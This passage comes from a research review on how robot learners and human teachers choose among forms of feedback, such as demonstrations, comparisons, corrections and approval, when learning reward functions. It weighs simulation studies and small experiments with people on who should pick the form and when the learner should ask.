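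The best form also changes as the learner learns more. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons in four grid worlds and measured its regret in four others, averaging over 50 true reward functions. The learner did best by asking for demonstrations at first, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to settle the details. With both forms available, it ended with lower regret than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than with comparisons alone. However, the study assumed that the teacher never made mistakes and that every query took the same effort, and both assumptions favour demonstrations.

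*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that if a learner will receive demonstrations and also choose some comparisons, collecting the demonstrations first gives it at least as much information as the reverse order. The learner can choose comparisons that address what the demonstrations left open, but it has no such control over the demonstrations. This result is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' warning against always collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. The theorem assumes that the teacher will give both, whereas Ghosal and colleagues ask whether a demonstration is worth requesting at all, and for the owner with the awkward controls it isn't.

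A robot can also choose better comparisons if it knows what earlier teaching failed to cover. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first works out from its teaching data which features of the task the person conveyed poorly. Earlier systems responded to such gaps by asking the person to try again, which puts the burden on someone who has already struggled. This robot instead builds the gaps into its starting belief, chooses comparisons that target them, and explains what to look for. In simulation, the better starting belief alone beat standard active learning from comparisons by up to 30.8% when there were few queries.

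### Putting a price on an answer

Dividing gain by cost makes sense if the teacher has a fixed amount of time and the learner wants to get the most out of it. Another approach is to subtract the cost from the gain. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a method of this kind as a baseline, with a scale factor that makes costs comparable with information. Subtraction gives the learner a reason to stop asking, because eventually no answer will be worth its cost. A ratio gives no such reason, since some form of feedback always ranks first, however small its gain.

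Subtraction can pick the wrong form if the learner looks only one query ahead. In the invented example with a perfect owner, suppose a minute of the owner's time counts as one bit. The demonstration then has a net value of 1 bit and the comparison 0.83, so the robot asks for the demonstration. But two comparisons would have given the same two bits in a third of the time.

The same baseline also includes what a demonstration adds to the robot's skills. The owner who drives the robot round the rug shows it what to prefer, and may also show it how to make the turn. The basic rule assumes that the learner can already do what it learns to prefer, so the rule undervalues demonstrations for a learner that can't.

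People may also ignore a request. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that has to avoid side effects such as breaking vases, and that can ask for seven forms of feedback, from approval to a record of where the person looks. The robot first picks the situations to ask about, then chooses one form for all of them. It scores each form by

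P(answer) / (gap × cost) + a bonus for forms it has seldom received.

The gap is the difference that remained between the person's feedback and the robot's model of side effects after the robot last learned from that form. The robot therefore relies on its past experience with each form, whereas Jeon and colleagues' learner would predict the gain. It needs the bonus so that one bad early result doesn't stop it from ever asking for that form again.

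How the robot interprets each form of feedback matters as much as the scoring. In Anand and Saisubramanian's set-up, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking it on a hard floor is a severe one. An ordinary correction doesn't distinguish the two, so the robot records both as severe unless the person adds a note. Comparisons can be worse, because the person has to pick one action even if both are safe, and the robot records the other as unacceptable. A comparison that seems to require little effort may therefore introduce an error that takes more feedback to correct.

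### The form as evidence

All of this assumes that the learner picks the form. If the teacher picks it, the pick is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice, and they model it in two stages. First the person chooses a form, then they choose what to say or do within it. The first stage uses the same formula as the second:

P(form i | r) = exp(β₀ × R(i, r)) / Σ exp(β₀ × R(j, r)),

where the sum runs over all the available forms j, and R(i, r) is the average reward of the behaviour that would result if the person used form i as reliably as they normally do. The new coefficient, β₀, measures how good the person is at picking a suitable form. The learner multiplies this probability by the probability of the particular feedback within the form, and updates its belief on the product.

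Another invented example shows what the first stage adds. A robot is heading across lava towards a goal worth one point. Crossing the lava loses either three points or none, and the robot considers both equally likely. The owner can switch the robot off, which scores zero, or correct its path, but every correction also crosses the lava. Both coefficients are 1, and the owner switches the robot off. If the robot considers only the choice between switching off and doing nothing, it becomes 77% sure that the lava loses points. If it also considers that the owner could have corrected it and didn't, it becomes 87% sure.

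Jeon and colleagues used this layout in one version of their lava simulation. In another, they moved the lava so that a good correction was available, and the simulated teacher used it. Because the teacher hadn't used the off switch, the learner could infer that reaching the goal was important. In both versions, a learner that took the meta-choice into account had lower regret in new environments than one that didn't, and its advantage grew as β₀ rose. It had no advantage when β₀ was zero, where the form is random.

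These learners knew the teacher's β₀. When Jeon and colleagues gave the learner a wrong value, the error did serious harm if the teacher chose forms at random, but it hardly changed the learner's belief if the teacher had at least moderate skill in choosing them. The researchers conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice when a person seems bad at it.

A person may also choose well, but for reasons that have little to do with the reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues report an earlier finding that people usually preferred to re-rank the robot's proposals when it had many possible actions, and to adjust its path slightly when the task was complex. These habits are sensible, but they reflect convenience. If an owner presses the off switch because it is within reach, a learner using the two-stage model will treat the choice as a sign that the owner thinks every correction would be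 worse. Jeon and colleagues note that one could add the person's effort to the model. The learner would then have to know how much effort each form takes that person.

A learner can get at most one bit of extra information from the teacher's choice between two forms of feedback, and at most 2.3 bits from a choice among five, even if the teacher chooses perfectly. That could be a lot for a learner that gets one piece of feedback a day. But if the teacher prefers a slow, unreliable form, the extra information may not make up for the time it takes.

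### Demonstrating in order to teach

The teacher also has choices within a form of feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way of learning from demonstrations, assumes that the person does the task as well as possible for its own sake. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that demonstrating a task this way can be a poor way to teach. In its game, the person and the robot both receive the reward given by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The person teaches and the robot learns because this raises their shared reward, although neither is instructed to do so.

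In their main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ points to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02 points, and making one of each earns 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 points, and if it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 points, the person gains 4.1. The best teacher makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

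Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a map its user valued. The expert demonstrator drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had lower regret after the instructive demonstrations, even though its ordinary learning algorithm treated them as expert ones.

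In principle, the game also answers the question of who should choose. Its best solutions can include both instruction by the person and questions from the robot. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of making coffee, the person might explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the steam button does. But finding those solutions takes a lot of computation, and they work only if both players follow a plan agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational person, but faster computation doesn't ensure that a real owner will follow the plan. In their larger games, the simulated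 person still taught, and the robot earned more by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

People do change their demonstrations when they mean to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points. Half of them played for their own points. The other half also earned whatever another person later scored after watching them. The second group deliberately visited different safe colours and recrossed tiles about 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the first group. They earned no fewer points than the first group. A standard algorithm that treats demonstrations as people simply doing the task learned more accurately from the second group which colours lost points.

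### Reading too much into a lesson

If people teach on purpose, a robot that expects them to should learn more. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the robot wrongly expects this. They call a person literal if the person just does the task, and a robot literal if it assumes the person is literal. A pedagogic person acts to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

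Suppose the robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and considers both answers equally likely. It sees its owner take the pavement. A literal owner who doesn't mind the grass would take the grass or the pavement equally often, so the literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic owner who didn't mind the grass would have walked on it to show that it was allowed, so the pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits. If the owner is literal, doesn't mind the grass and happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot will avoid the grass unnecessarily.

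Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mismatch is never better than the opposite one, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff:

| Person | Robot | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | Best |
| Pedagogic | Literal | Second |
| Literal | Literal | Third |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Worst |

The ranking follows from three comparisons, and neighbouring ranks can tie. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person improves on a literal one when the robot is literal, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

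With real demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot did even better than the theorem predicts. It inferred the right reward function at least as often as the pedagogic robot did, even from people who were trying to teach, though its lead in that group was not statistically significant. One reason is that many of those people taught only some of the time. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the simulated pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

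When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people's demonstrations much more accurately, the robot inferred the reward function no better. They proved that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about what they want. Peltola and colleagues' word search gave a more hopeful result for learners that allow for both kinds of teacher.

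Milli and Dragan tested only demonstrations, but their proof covers any game with a shared payoff, so it should also apply to the choice of form. The person can pick the form that would best inform a robot that takes feedback at face value, and the robot can then take it at face value. The robot benefits from a skilled teacher without relying on that skill. It gives up the extra evidence in the person's choice of form, but avoids the risk of misreading it.

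### What the learner has to know beforehand

The learner's rule has its own assumptions, starting with costs. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot is given a cost for each form and a probability that the person will answer, either by an expert or from earlier interactions. Both stay fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person never gets tired of demonstrating. Ghosal and colleagues leave costs out and name them as future work. In the example with the perfect owner, ignoring costs would be enough to make the robot ask for a demonstration, even though a comparison yields three times as much per minute.

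The learner also needs an error rate for each form, and underestimating that rate is more serious than overestimating it. Suppose the robot treats demonstrations as perfect when they are right 40% of the time. After one demonstration, it assigns 100% probability to a conclusion that is wrong 60% of the time. If it instead assumes that a perfect demonstrator is right 40% of the time, its best guess is right from the first demonstration, but it needs six demonstrations of the same route to become 96% sure. Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of this. With a perfect teacher, the true reward function is among those that fit the feedback best, whatever β the learner assumes. When a teacher makes a poor choice, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend assuming a low β when in doubt.

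Guessing low can still lead the learner to ask for the wrong form. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and a learner that assumed 1 for all three. The learner therefore underrated comparisons, and most of the damage came from the queries it picked as a result. When demonstrations were the most reliable form and the learner overrated every form, the damage came mainly from how it interpreted the answers.

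The researchers also estimated β from real people. Seven participants gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons, for five known reward functions. For each reward function, the learner estimated the participant's β from their responses for the other four. Compared with assuming a β of 1, this reduced regret for demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose between the two forms. But the method requires people to pursue goals that the researchers have assigned, and the owner of a new robot may find it odd to start by acting on preferences they don't have.

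Finally, the true reward function has to be on the learner's list. The robot in the example considers only the rug and the lamp. Suppose its owner also wants it to keep away from a sleeping dog. Every reward function on the list predicts the same answers to a question about the dog, so the calculated gain from asking is zero. The robot therefore never asks, even if the owner could answer easily and reliably.

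## Simulated teachers: does calculating the best form pay

Researchers have tested the learner's rule mainly on simulated teachers, which are programs that answer queries from a known reward function. Researchers can run hundreds of lessons with such a program, and because they know its reward function, they can measure the learner's error exactly. In most of these simulations, a learner that picks the form of feedback does better than one that uses a single form throughout. It is less clear that such a learner does better than one that follows a simple rule written in advance, such as "demonstrations first, then comparisons".

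### Where "demonstrations first" comes from

Jeon and colleagues found this order when they let a learner choose between the two forms. The grids were 25 by 25 squares, and the reward depended on how much red, green and blue each square contained. The learner had ten queries. It kept a list of the reward functions that fitted every answer so far and asked for whichever form would leave the shortest list, rather than calculating expected information gain. For a demonstration it used the average length of the remaining list, and for a comparison it used the length after the less helpful answer.

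The rule explains why demonstrations come first and comparisons later. A comparison has two answers, so the less helpful one leaves at least half the list of possible reward functions. A demonstration can leave far less while the list is long, because different reward functions have different best routes. After a few demonstrations, most of the remaining reward functions share the same best route, and another demonstration would only repeat it. A comparison between two mediocre routes can still separate these reward functions if they rank the routes differently.

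Jeon and colleagues took the result as support for two earlier projects, one on robot motion and one on Atari games, whose designers had fixed the same order by hand. But a designer who can guess the order doesn't need to calculate it, and they didn't test whether their learner does better than one with a hand-fixed order. They compared it only with learners that used one form of feedback.

### INQUIRE

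Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, did include a fixed order among their baselines. Their learner chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approval by repeating five steps:

1. It holds a set of guesses about how much the teacher values each feature of a route. At the start, the guesses are random.
2. It generates random routes from wherever the robot happens to be.
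3. For each form, it builds queries from those routes and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain, which it calculates over its guesses.
4. It divides each form's best gain by the logarithm of that form's cost, and asks the query with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to its record, draws new random guesses, and adjusts each one to explain the whole record as well as possible. The average of the guesses is its current estimate.

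The simulated teacher taught four tasks: estimating eight hidden numbers directly, controlling a simple mechanical system, landing a spacecraft in a video game, and arranging toppings on a pizza. Every task except the first had two versions, one where the robot started somewhere new for each query and one where it asked all 20 queries from the same starting point. The baselines were four learners that each used only one form of feedback, and DemPref, the fixed-order method from the robot motion project, which asks for three demonstrations and then only comparisons.

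On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned the most accurate reward functions and produced the best behaviour. Its lead was clearest when the starting point never changed. A perfect teacher then gives nearly the same demonstration every time, so a learner that keeps asking for demonstrations soon stops learning.

When all forms were assigned the same cost, INQUIRE requested one demonstration in three of the four tasks and then switched to comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in the landing game. In the number-estimation task, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then switched to comparisons. Fitzgerald and colleagues had turned demonstrations off for that task, so corrections were the most open-ended form available. INQUIRE therefore moved from an open-ended form to a narrow one in every task, but at very different points. By its calculations, DemPref's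 three demonstrations were too many for the first three tasks, and three corrections would have been too few for number estimation.

This is decent evidence that the switching point should depend on the task. It's weaker evidence that choosing the form caused the improvement over DemPref, because the two methods also pick comparisons differently. INQUIRE uses information gain, while DemPref uses the older volume removal method. The baselines did not include a learner that always asked for one demonstration and then picked comparisons by information gain. Such a learner would have behaved almost exactly like INQUIRE in three tasks.

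The approval-only learner was also at a disadvantage because it treated an approved route as better than all the others it had generated. The simulated teacher actually approved any route that scored above a threshold. An owner who says "fine" to a passable route would mislead the learner in the same way.

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), a thesis by one of INQUIRE's developers, reports a less favourable result with a related learner. The simulated teacher and the learner each represented preferences about pizza toppings in one of three ways, which made nine pairings. One representation gave each feature a weight, another added a target value for each feature, and the third gave weights to a few preset values. In eight of the nine pairings, learners that had received only demonstrations did at least as well after 20 queries as learners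 that chose the form of feedback. When teacher and learner both used weights and target values, for example, demonstrations alone scored 0.998 and the learner's choice scored 0.926, where 1 is perfect.

This is partly because Callaghan scored the learner's pizza by its similarity to the teacher's ideal pizza, which is exactly what a demonstration shows. INQUIRE's main measure was how close the learner came to the teacher's underlying weights. The scores also varied a lot between the ten sessions for each pairing. Even so, the learner could have asked only for demonstrations and didn't, so its estimates of information gain were a poor guide to the score. The choice of form also depended on the learner's representation, so an engineer who picks the representation influences what the teacher will have to do. Learners with target values tended to move from demonstrations to comparisons, while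 the others mostly kept asking for demonstrations.

### What INQUIRE charges for a demonstration

Fitzgerald and colleagues also ran INQUIRE with different costs for the four forms. They set the costs themselves, as an example, and did not measure them. Because the learner divides by the logarithm of the cost, the differences shrink:

| Form | Cost | Logarithm of cost | Cost relative to approval | Relative cost the learner uses |
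|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 3.00 | 4 | 1.86 |
| Correction | 15 | 2.71 | 3 | 1.68 |
| Comparison | 10 | 2.30 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Approval | 5 | 1.61 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a learner expects 2 bits of information from a demonstration and 0.8 from an approval. The approval gives more information per unit of cost, 0.16 bits against 0.10. But the learner divides by the logarithm of the cost, which gives the demonstration the higher score, 0.67 against 0.50, so it asks for the demonstration. It picks the less efficient form in this way whenever it expects between 1.86 and 4 times as much information from a demonstration as from an approval.

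The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of measurement. If the costs of 20 and 5 were minutes, writing them as 1,200 and 300 seconds would reduce the demonstration's relative cost from 1.86 to 1.24. A cost of 1 would make the learner divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself avoids both problems.

Even with these compressed costs, INQUIRE asked for many more approvals than before, and it had the best average trade-off between accuracy and accumulated cost. The approvals came at the start in the mechanical system, in the middle of the number task, and throughout the landing game. The earlier order of one demonstration followed by comparisons disappeared once the forms had different costs. If the costs had been in proportion, the learner would presumably have asked for still more approvals, but Fitzgerald and colleagues did not test this.

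### Teachers who make mistakes

INQUIRE's teacher never erred, and the learner assumed a rationality coefficient, β, of 20 for every form, which is close to perfection. Fitzgerald and colleagues name this as a limitation. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are the more informative form when people err often, so a learner that knows its teacher is unreliable should start with them. The advice to start with demonstrations comes from simulations that assumed a reliable teacher, and it is good advice for that case.

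With a fixed order, the learner also can't respond to a poor demonstrator. By INQUIRE's measure, DemPref's three opening demonstrations take as much effort as six comparisons. If the owner drives the robot badly, that effort produces misleading evidence.

Real people's mistakes are often systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated teachers with consistent biases. One was short-sighted, another judged a route mainly by its most intense moment, and a third was too optimistic about where its moves would lead. Estimating β helped with the first two biases, even though the formula describes random error. For a teacher with both of these biases, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with β estimated, and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases, though the margins of error were wide. For the optimistic teacher, estimating β made no difference.

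A bias can also affect one form of feedback but not another. Someone who misjudges where a move will lead will plan a bad demonstration, but can still compare two finished routes, because comparing them requires no prediction. A learner that recognised the problem could avoid it by asking for comparisons. This is perhaps the best argument for letting the learner choose, since an over-optimistic teacher is unlikely to notice the problem.

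However, estimating β took four times as much feedback as teaching the target reward function. For each form, the simulated teacher gave five pieces of feedback on each of four practice reward functions, then five on the one the learner had to learn. The extra feedback could be worthwhile if one person teaches the same robot many things.

The results of their study with seven people matched the simulations, but the design made this likely. In the demonstrations, the marker moved six squares a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. In the comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw a count of how long each route spent on each colour. Everyone gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons regardless of what the learner chose, and the learner selected from those answers. The results support calibrating a learner that chooses the form of feedback, but the study did not compare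 such a learner with a fixed order or with people choosing the form themselves.

### Learning from experience which form pays

A learner can also find out by trial and error which form helps it most. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, did this with a system that translates German into English. They had trained it on general text and were adapting it to transcripts of talks. For each sentence, a second neural network, the regulator, chose whether the system would learn from a full correction of its translation, a marking of the parts that were right, or self-supervision, in which the system trains on its own translation without human help. In one version the regulator could also skip the sentence.

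After each batch of 32 sentences, the regulator received a reward for each choice:

reward = improvement in translation quality / (cost + 1).

The effort of a correction was counted as the number of characters a person would have to change, and the effort of a marking as the number of words to click. Self-supervision counted as no effort. The simulated teacher produced both corrections and markings by comparing the system's output with an existing human translation. Kreutzer and Riezler's regulator and Anand and Saisubramanian's robot both rely on past experience with each form of feedback, but the regulator measures the improvement directly.

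These were the results on test sentences from the talks. Quality is in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation:

| What the system learned from | Quality | Human cost (characters and clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.84 | 0 |
| Corrections only | 25.60 | 417,000 |
| Markings only | 25.10 | 32,000 |
| Self-supervision only | 25.33 | 0 |
| Regulator: corrections or markings | 25.27 | 88,000 |
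| Regulator: also self-supervision | 25.23 | 18,000 |
| Regulator: also skipping | 25.23 | 68,000 |

The regulator with three options got about half the improvement of full correction with a twenty-third of the human effort. But self-supervision alone scored slightly higher than every version of the regulator and needed no human feedback. The differences are within the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that the human feedback the regulator requested produced no measurable improvement on this test.

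The regulator did better on a collection of books. Kreutzer and Riezler reused the choices it had learned on the talks to train a fresh copy of the general translator. The version that mixed corrections and markings scored 15.00, compared with 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-supervision, and took about a seventh of the effort of correcting everything. They suggest that the books' human translations were freer, so the system learned less from having its output corrected to match them word for word. Mixing in a weaker form of feedback can help when the strongest form is unreliable.

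The regulator took every sentence as input before choosing a form of feedback, but it seems to have made little use of that input. Its results closely matched those of a simple rule that picks the form with the best record three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It had learned a good mix of forms but hardly anything about which form each sentence needed. Part of the reason is that it received one reward for a whole batch, which did not indicate which sentence had helped.

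### Choosing the form or choosing the moment

*Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) compared a learner that calculated which type of question to ask next with learners that followed several fixed orders. A robot had to learn what counts as a main dish, a snack, a fruit and a drink. It could ask the teacher to show it an example of one of these, ask what a particular object was, or ask once which of its 90 measurements, such as colour or weight, mattered. The last question, a kind of language feedback, was the most valuable.

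On the easier of two tasks, every learner that followed a fixed order starting with the question about measurements levelled off after about 20 questions, while learners that asked only for examples or only for labels took about 40. A learner that picked questions at random improved sharply whenever it asked about the measurements, and otherwise did no better than the single-form learners. The calculating learner chose questions by how much they should sharpen the distinction between categories and keep the examples evenly spread among them, and it asked nothing if no question would help. It did about as well as the learners that followed a fixed order.

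In the harder task, the objects changed during the lesson, for instance from whole fruit to sliced. When the scene changed at every step, the calculating learner again performed about as well as the fixed orders. When it changed every 20 steps, the calculating learner did clearly better because it could stay silent. It waited for changes and spread its 60 questions over 374 steps, or about 19 scenes, while the learners with fixed orders asked at every step and ran out after three scenes.

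So the advantage came from deciding when to ask, and a fixed order of forms that also waited for the scene to change might have done just as well. In the slowly changing scene, 52% of the calculating learner's questions were requests for examples, compared with about 13% for the fixed order that included a set number of them. Bullard and colleagues note that such requests usually take the teacher more time and effort, but they did not include that effort in the calculation.

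In these experiments, a short rule could achieve most of what the learner's choice did: one demonstration and then comparisons, a constant mix of corrections and markings, or asking the question about measurements first. The calculation was still useful for finding the rule. A designer who can run the calculation once in simulation may not need to build it into the robot, unless the right rule differs between teachers, as Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest.

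### Is information about the reward the right target?

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared more forms than any of these studies, though no learner chose among them. It simulated six forms: ratings from one to ten, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. The tests covered ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. For each form, a reward model learned from a fixed set of 10,000 items, and a new agent then trained on that model's scores.

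The two kinds of description generally gave the best results and held up well when the researchers added errors, but demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. A learner that could tell which environment it was in could therefore benefit from choosing the form. Combining all the forms by averaging the six reward models was less dependable. It matched the best single form for one running robot, but did no better than the average form for a two-legged walker.

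Descriptions did well largely because the teacher was simulated. A program grouped similar moments of behaviour into 10,000 clusters and labelled each with its average true reward, which no owner could do. The study also gave every form of feedback the same number of items and did not account for how long each would take a person.

The paper's most troubling finding for a learner that calculates information gain is that reward models that agreed closely with the true reward function did not reliably produce good agents. In one task with a four-legged robot, the reward model was accurate but the agent did poorly. With a humanoid robot, a reward model trained on demonstrations correlated little with the true reward, yet the agent came close to expert performance. If knowledge of the reward function is only loosely related to how well the robot behaves, the most informative form of feedback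 may not be the most useful one.

Two newer simulations, both from 2026, improve how a form is used rather than how it is chosen. Merker and colleagues' robot asks for better comparisons. Larian and colleagues' simulated teacher picks better items within each form, which makes the choice of form matter less.

### What a simulated teacher leaves out

A simulated teacher doesn't get tired, resent questions or misread them. This favours learners that ask many small questions. When INQUIRE replaces one demonstration with four approvals, the costs are equal on paper, but a person may find four interruptions more annoying than one longer task. Bullard and colleagues' learner needed someone available for 374 steps instead of 60, and its score took no account of the waiting. (One of the researchers acted as the teacher.)

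The learner's calculations can also keep people waiting. In Callaghan's study with eleven human teachers, generating routes for a single query in the landing game would have taken minutes, so the learner had to pick from 2,200 stored routes. The learner also chose the form of every query, so the study doesn't show which forms the participants would have chosen.

The effort assigned to each form of feedback is an assumption, and modest changes to it can alter the ranking. Kreutzer and Riezler counted typing and clicking but not reading. In two of their examples, correcting one sentence took 59 keystrokes and clicks, and marking another took 9. If reading a sentence and its translation takes as long as 30 keystrokes, the totals become 89 and 39, and the correction takes a little over twice as much effort as the marking instead of more than six times as much. Kreutzer and Riezler say that a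 study with real users would have to allow for effort and feedback that vary between people, between sentences and over time.

The most important omission from these simulations is a comparison between a learner that picks the form and a teacher who chooses it freely. Jeon and colleagues did simulate such a teacher in the lava experiment, but they used it to compare two ways of interpreting the teacher's choice, and never let a learner choose in the teacher's place. A fair comparison would be difficult to simulate because the programmer has to decide how good the teacher is at picking a form, which is the value of β₀ in Jeon and colleagues' model. With a β₀ of zero, the teacher should do worse than any sensible learner, and a higher value would improve the teacher's chances. The result would depend mostly on the value the programmer entered, and the right value has to come from watching people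 teach.

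## Experiments with people: who should direct the exchange

Unlike simulated teachers, human teachers forget, ignore questions and stop too early. The experiments with them are small, and most use tasks that a participant can master in minutes. These experiments still give a fair idea of which parts of teaching they do well and which they should leave to the learner.

### Teachers left to themselves

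Cakmak and Thomaz studied how people teach rules like HOUSE, a pink triangle on top of a square. In their first experiment, ten people taught a rule to a virtual agent however they liked, and ten others got everyday-language instructions for the optimal teaching sequence. Every lesson consisted of labelled objects, so the experiment tested the choice of examples while the form of feedback stayed fixed.

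Without instructions, people chose much better examples than chance would have, but their teaching was not optimal. The instructions helped significantly, mainly because people began to reverse all the irrelevant features at once. Even with instructions, people found it difficult to change the relevant features one at a time. Most lost track, then either stopped before they had given enough examples to determine the rule, or quizzed the agent until they found an object it was unsure about, a search that an active learner does automatically. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, again proposed using teaching algorithms to improve how people teach.

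### Two examples, then questions

In the second experiment, the agent could ask about objects only when the teacher pressed an "Any questions?" button. Ten people used the button as they pleased. Another ten received instructions for the first two examples only, then pressed the button and answered. All ten who received instructions taught the exact rule, with sequences of optimal or nearly optimal length.

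Cakmak and Thomaz scored each example by how much it improved the agent's accuracy, relative to the best example available at that moment. A redundant example scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1. The group that split the work averaged close to 1, significantly higher than the other three groups, which included one with full instructions but no questions and one with questions but no instructions.

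The split gave each side a task it could do. The teacher already knew which features were irrelevant, and the agent kept an exact record of which rules were still possible, which the teachers had failed to do themselves. The split also solved the problem of when to stop, because people kept pressing the button until the agent had no more questions, and by then only one rule was left.

These results come from groups of ten, compared across two experiments, on a task whose best teaching sequence the researchers already knew. For most tasks, nobody can write such instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people could still pick a good starting set of examples and leave the rest to the learner's questions. They also simulated a program that learned to sort emails from two newsgroups. The program did better when a teacher always showed it the most helpful next email than when it asked about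 the emails it was least sure of. However, the teacher had to know how each email would affect the program's accuracy, which a person could hardly work out.

### Who decides when the learner asks

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, varied the timing of questions. Their learner was Simon, a humanoid robot with a head and two arms, and 24 people taught it rules about pairs of coloured paper shapes. Each person taught four rules, one under each arrangement:

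| Arrangement | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| Passive | Never |
| Constant | After every labelled example |
| Selective | After an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing |
| On request | When the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

In the passive arrangement, only six of the 24 people taught the exact rule. When Simon asked questions, more people did, its final accuracy was higher, and it needed fewer examples. The three arrangements with questions did not differ significantly from one another, so the robot apparently learned just as well when the teacher controlled the timing.

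The robot's questions didn't save a significant amount of time. Teachers overestimated what the robot had learned when it was passive and stopped too early, but they underestimated it when it asked questions and kept teaching after it had finished learning. The questions led to a better-taught robot in roughly the same time, and a clear signal that the robot had finished might also have saved time.

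People had mixed feelings about constant questions. They found this arrangement the easiest, and one liked it because "I didn't have to think", but others disliked being asked so many questions or felt sidelined. When Cakmak and colleagues made people choose between the selective and on-request arrangements, two-thirds chose to trigger the questions themselves. The rest preferred the selective robot because it took less effort and felt more balanced. People rated all three arrangements with questions as more enjoyable than the silent robot, though, so teachers objected more to losing control than to being asked questions.

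The researchers had told people that they could ignore Simon's questions. People answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the others, though the researchers had expected them to ignore constant questions most often. One likely reason is that Simon could only ask the teacher to swap one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before a useful one. It asked useless questions more often in the selective and on-request arrangements. Some people noticed, tested Simon on the object instead of labelling it, and found that it could already answer correctly. To get answers, a learner should therefore avoid questions that look pointless.

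The design has two weaknesses. Everyone taught the passive robot first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each arrangement also came with its own rule, and people rated a lesson as easier when they found the rule more intuitive.

### Asking for help and stepping in

Timing matters more when the robot is already acting and could break something. The person can watch and step in, or the robot can ask for help when it is unsure. In simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian, corrections prevented damage with less feedback than other forms needed, but they required constant supervision. A robot that asks for help frees its owner to do something else, but its requests are interruptions. Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, warn that abrupt switches between unrelated situations strain people and may introduce errors into their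 demonstrations. The robot also has to recognise that it needs help. It won't ask if it is confident that it will miss a vase, even when an owner who was watching could see the vase wobble.

The Simon experiment suggests that letting the teacher decide when the robot asks questions reduces accuracy only slightly. In the virtual-reality study by Coroiu and colleagues, feedback that people gave at times they chose also reflected more accurately how safe they felt. But neither robot risked an accident while waiting for its teacher, so these results don't extend to emergencies.

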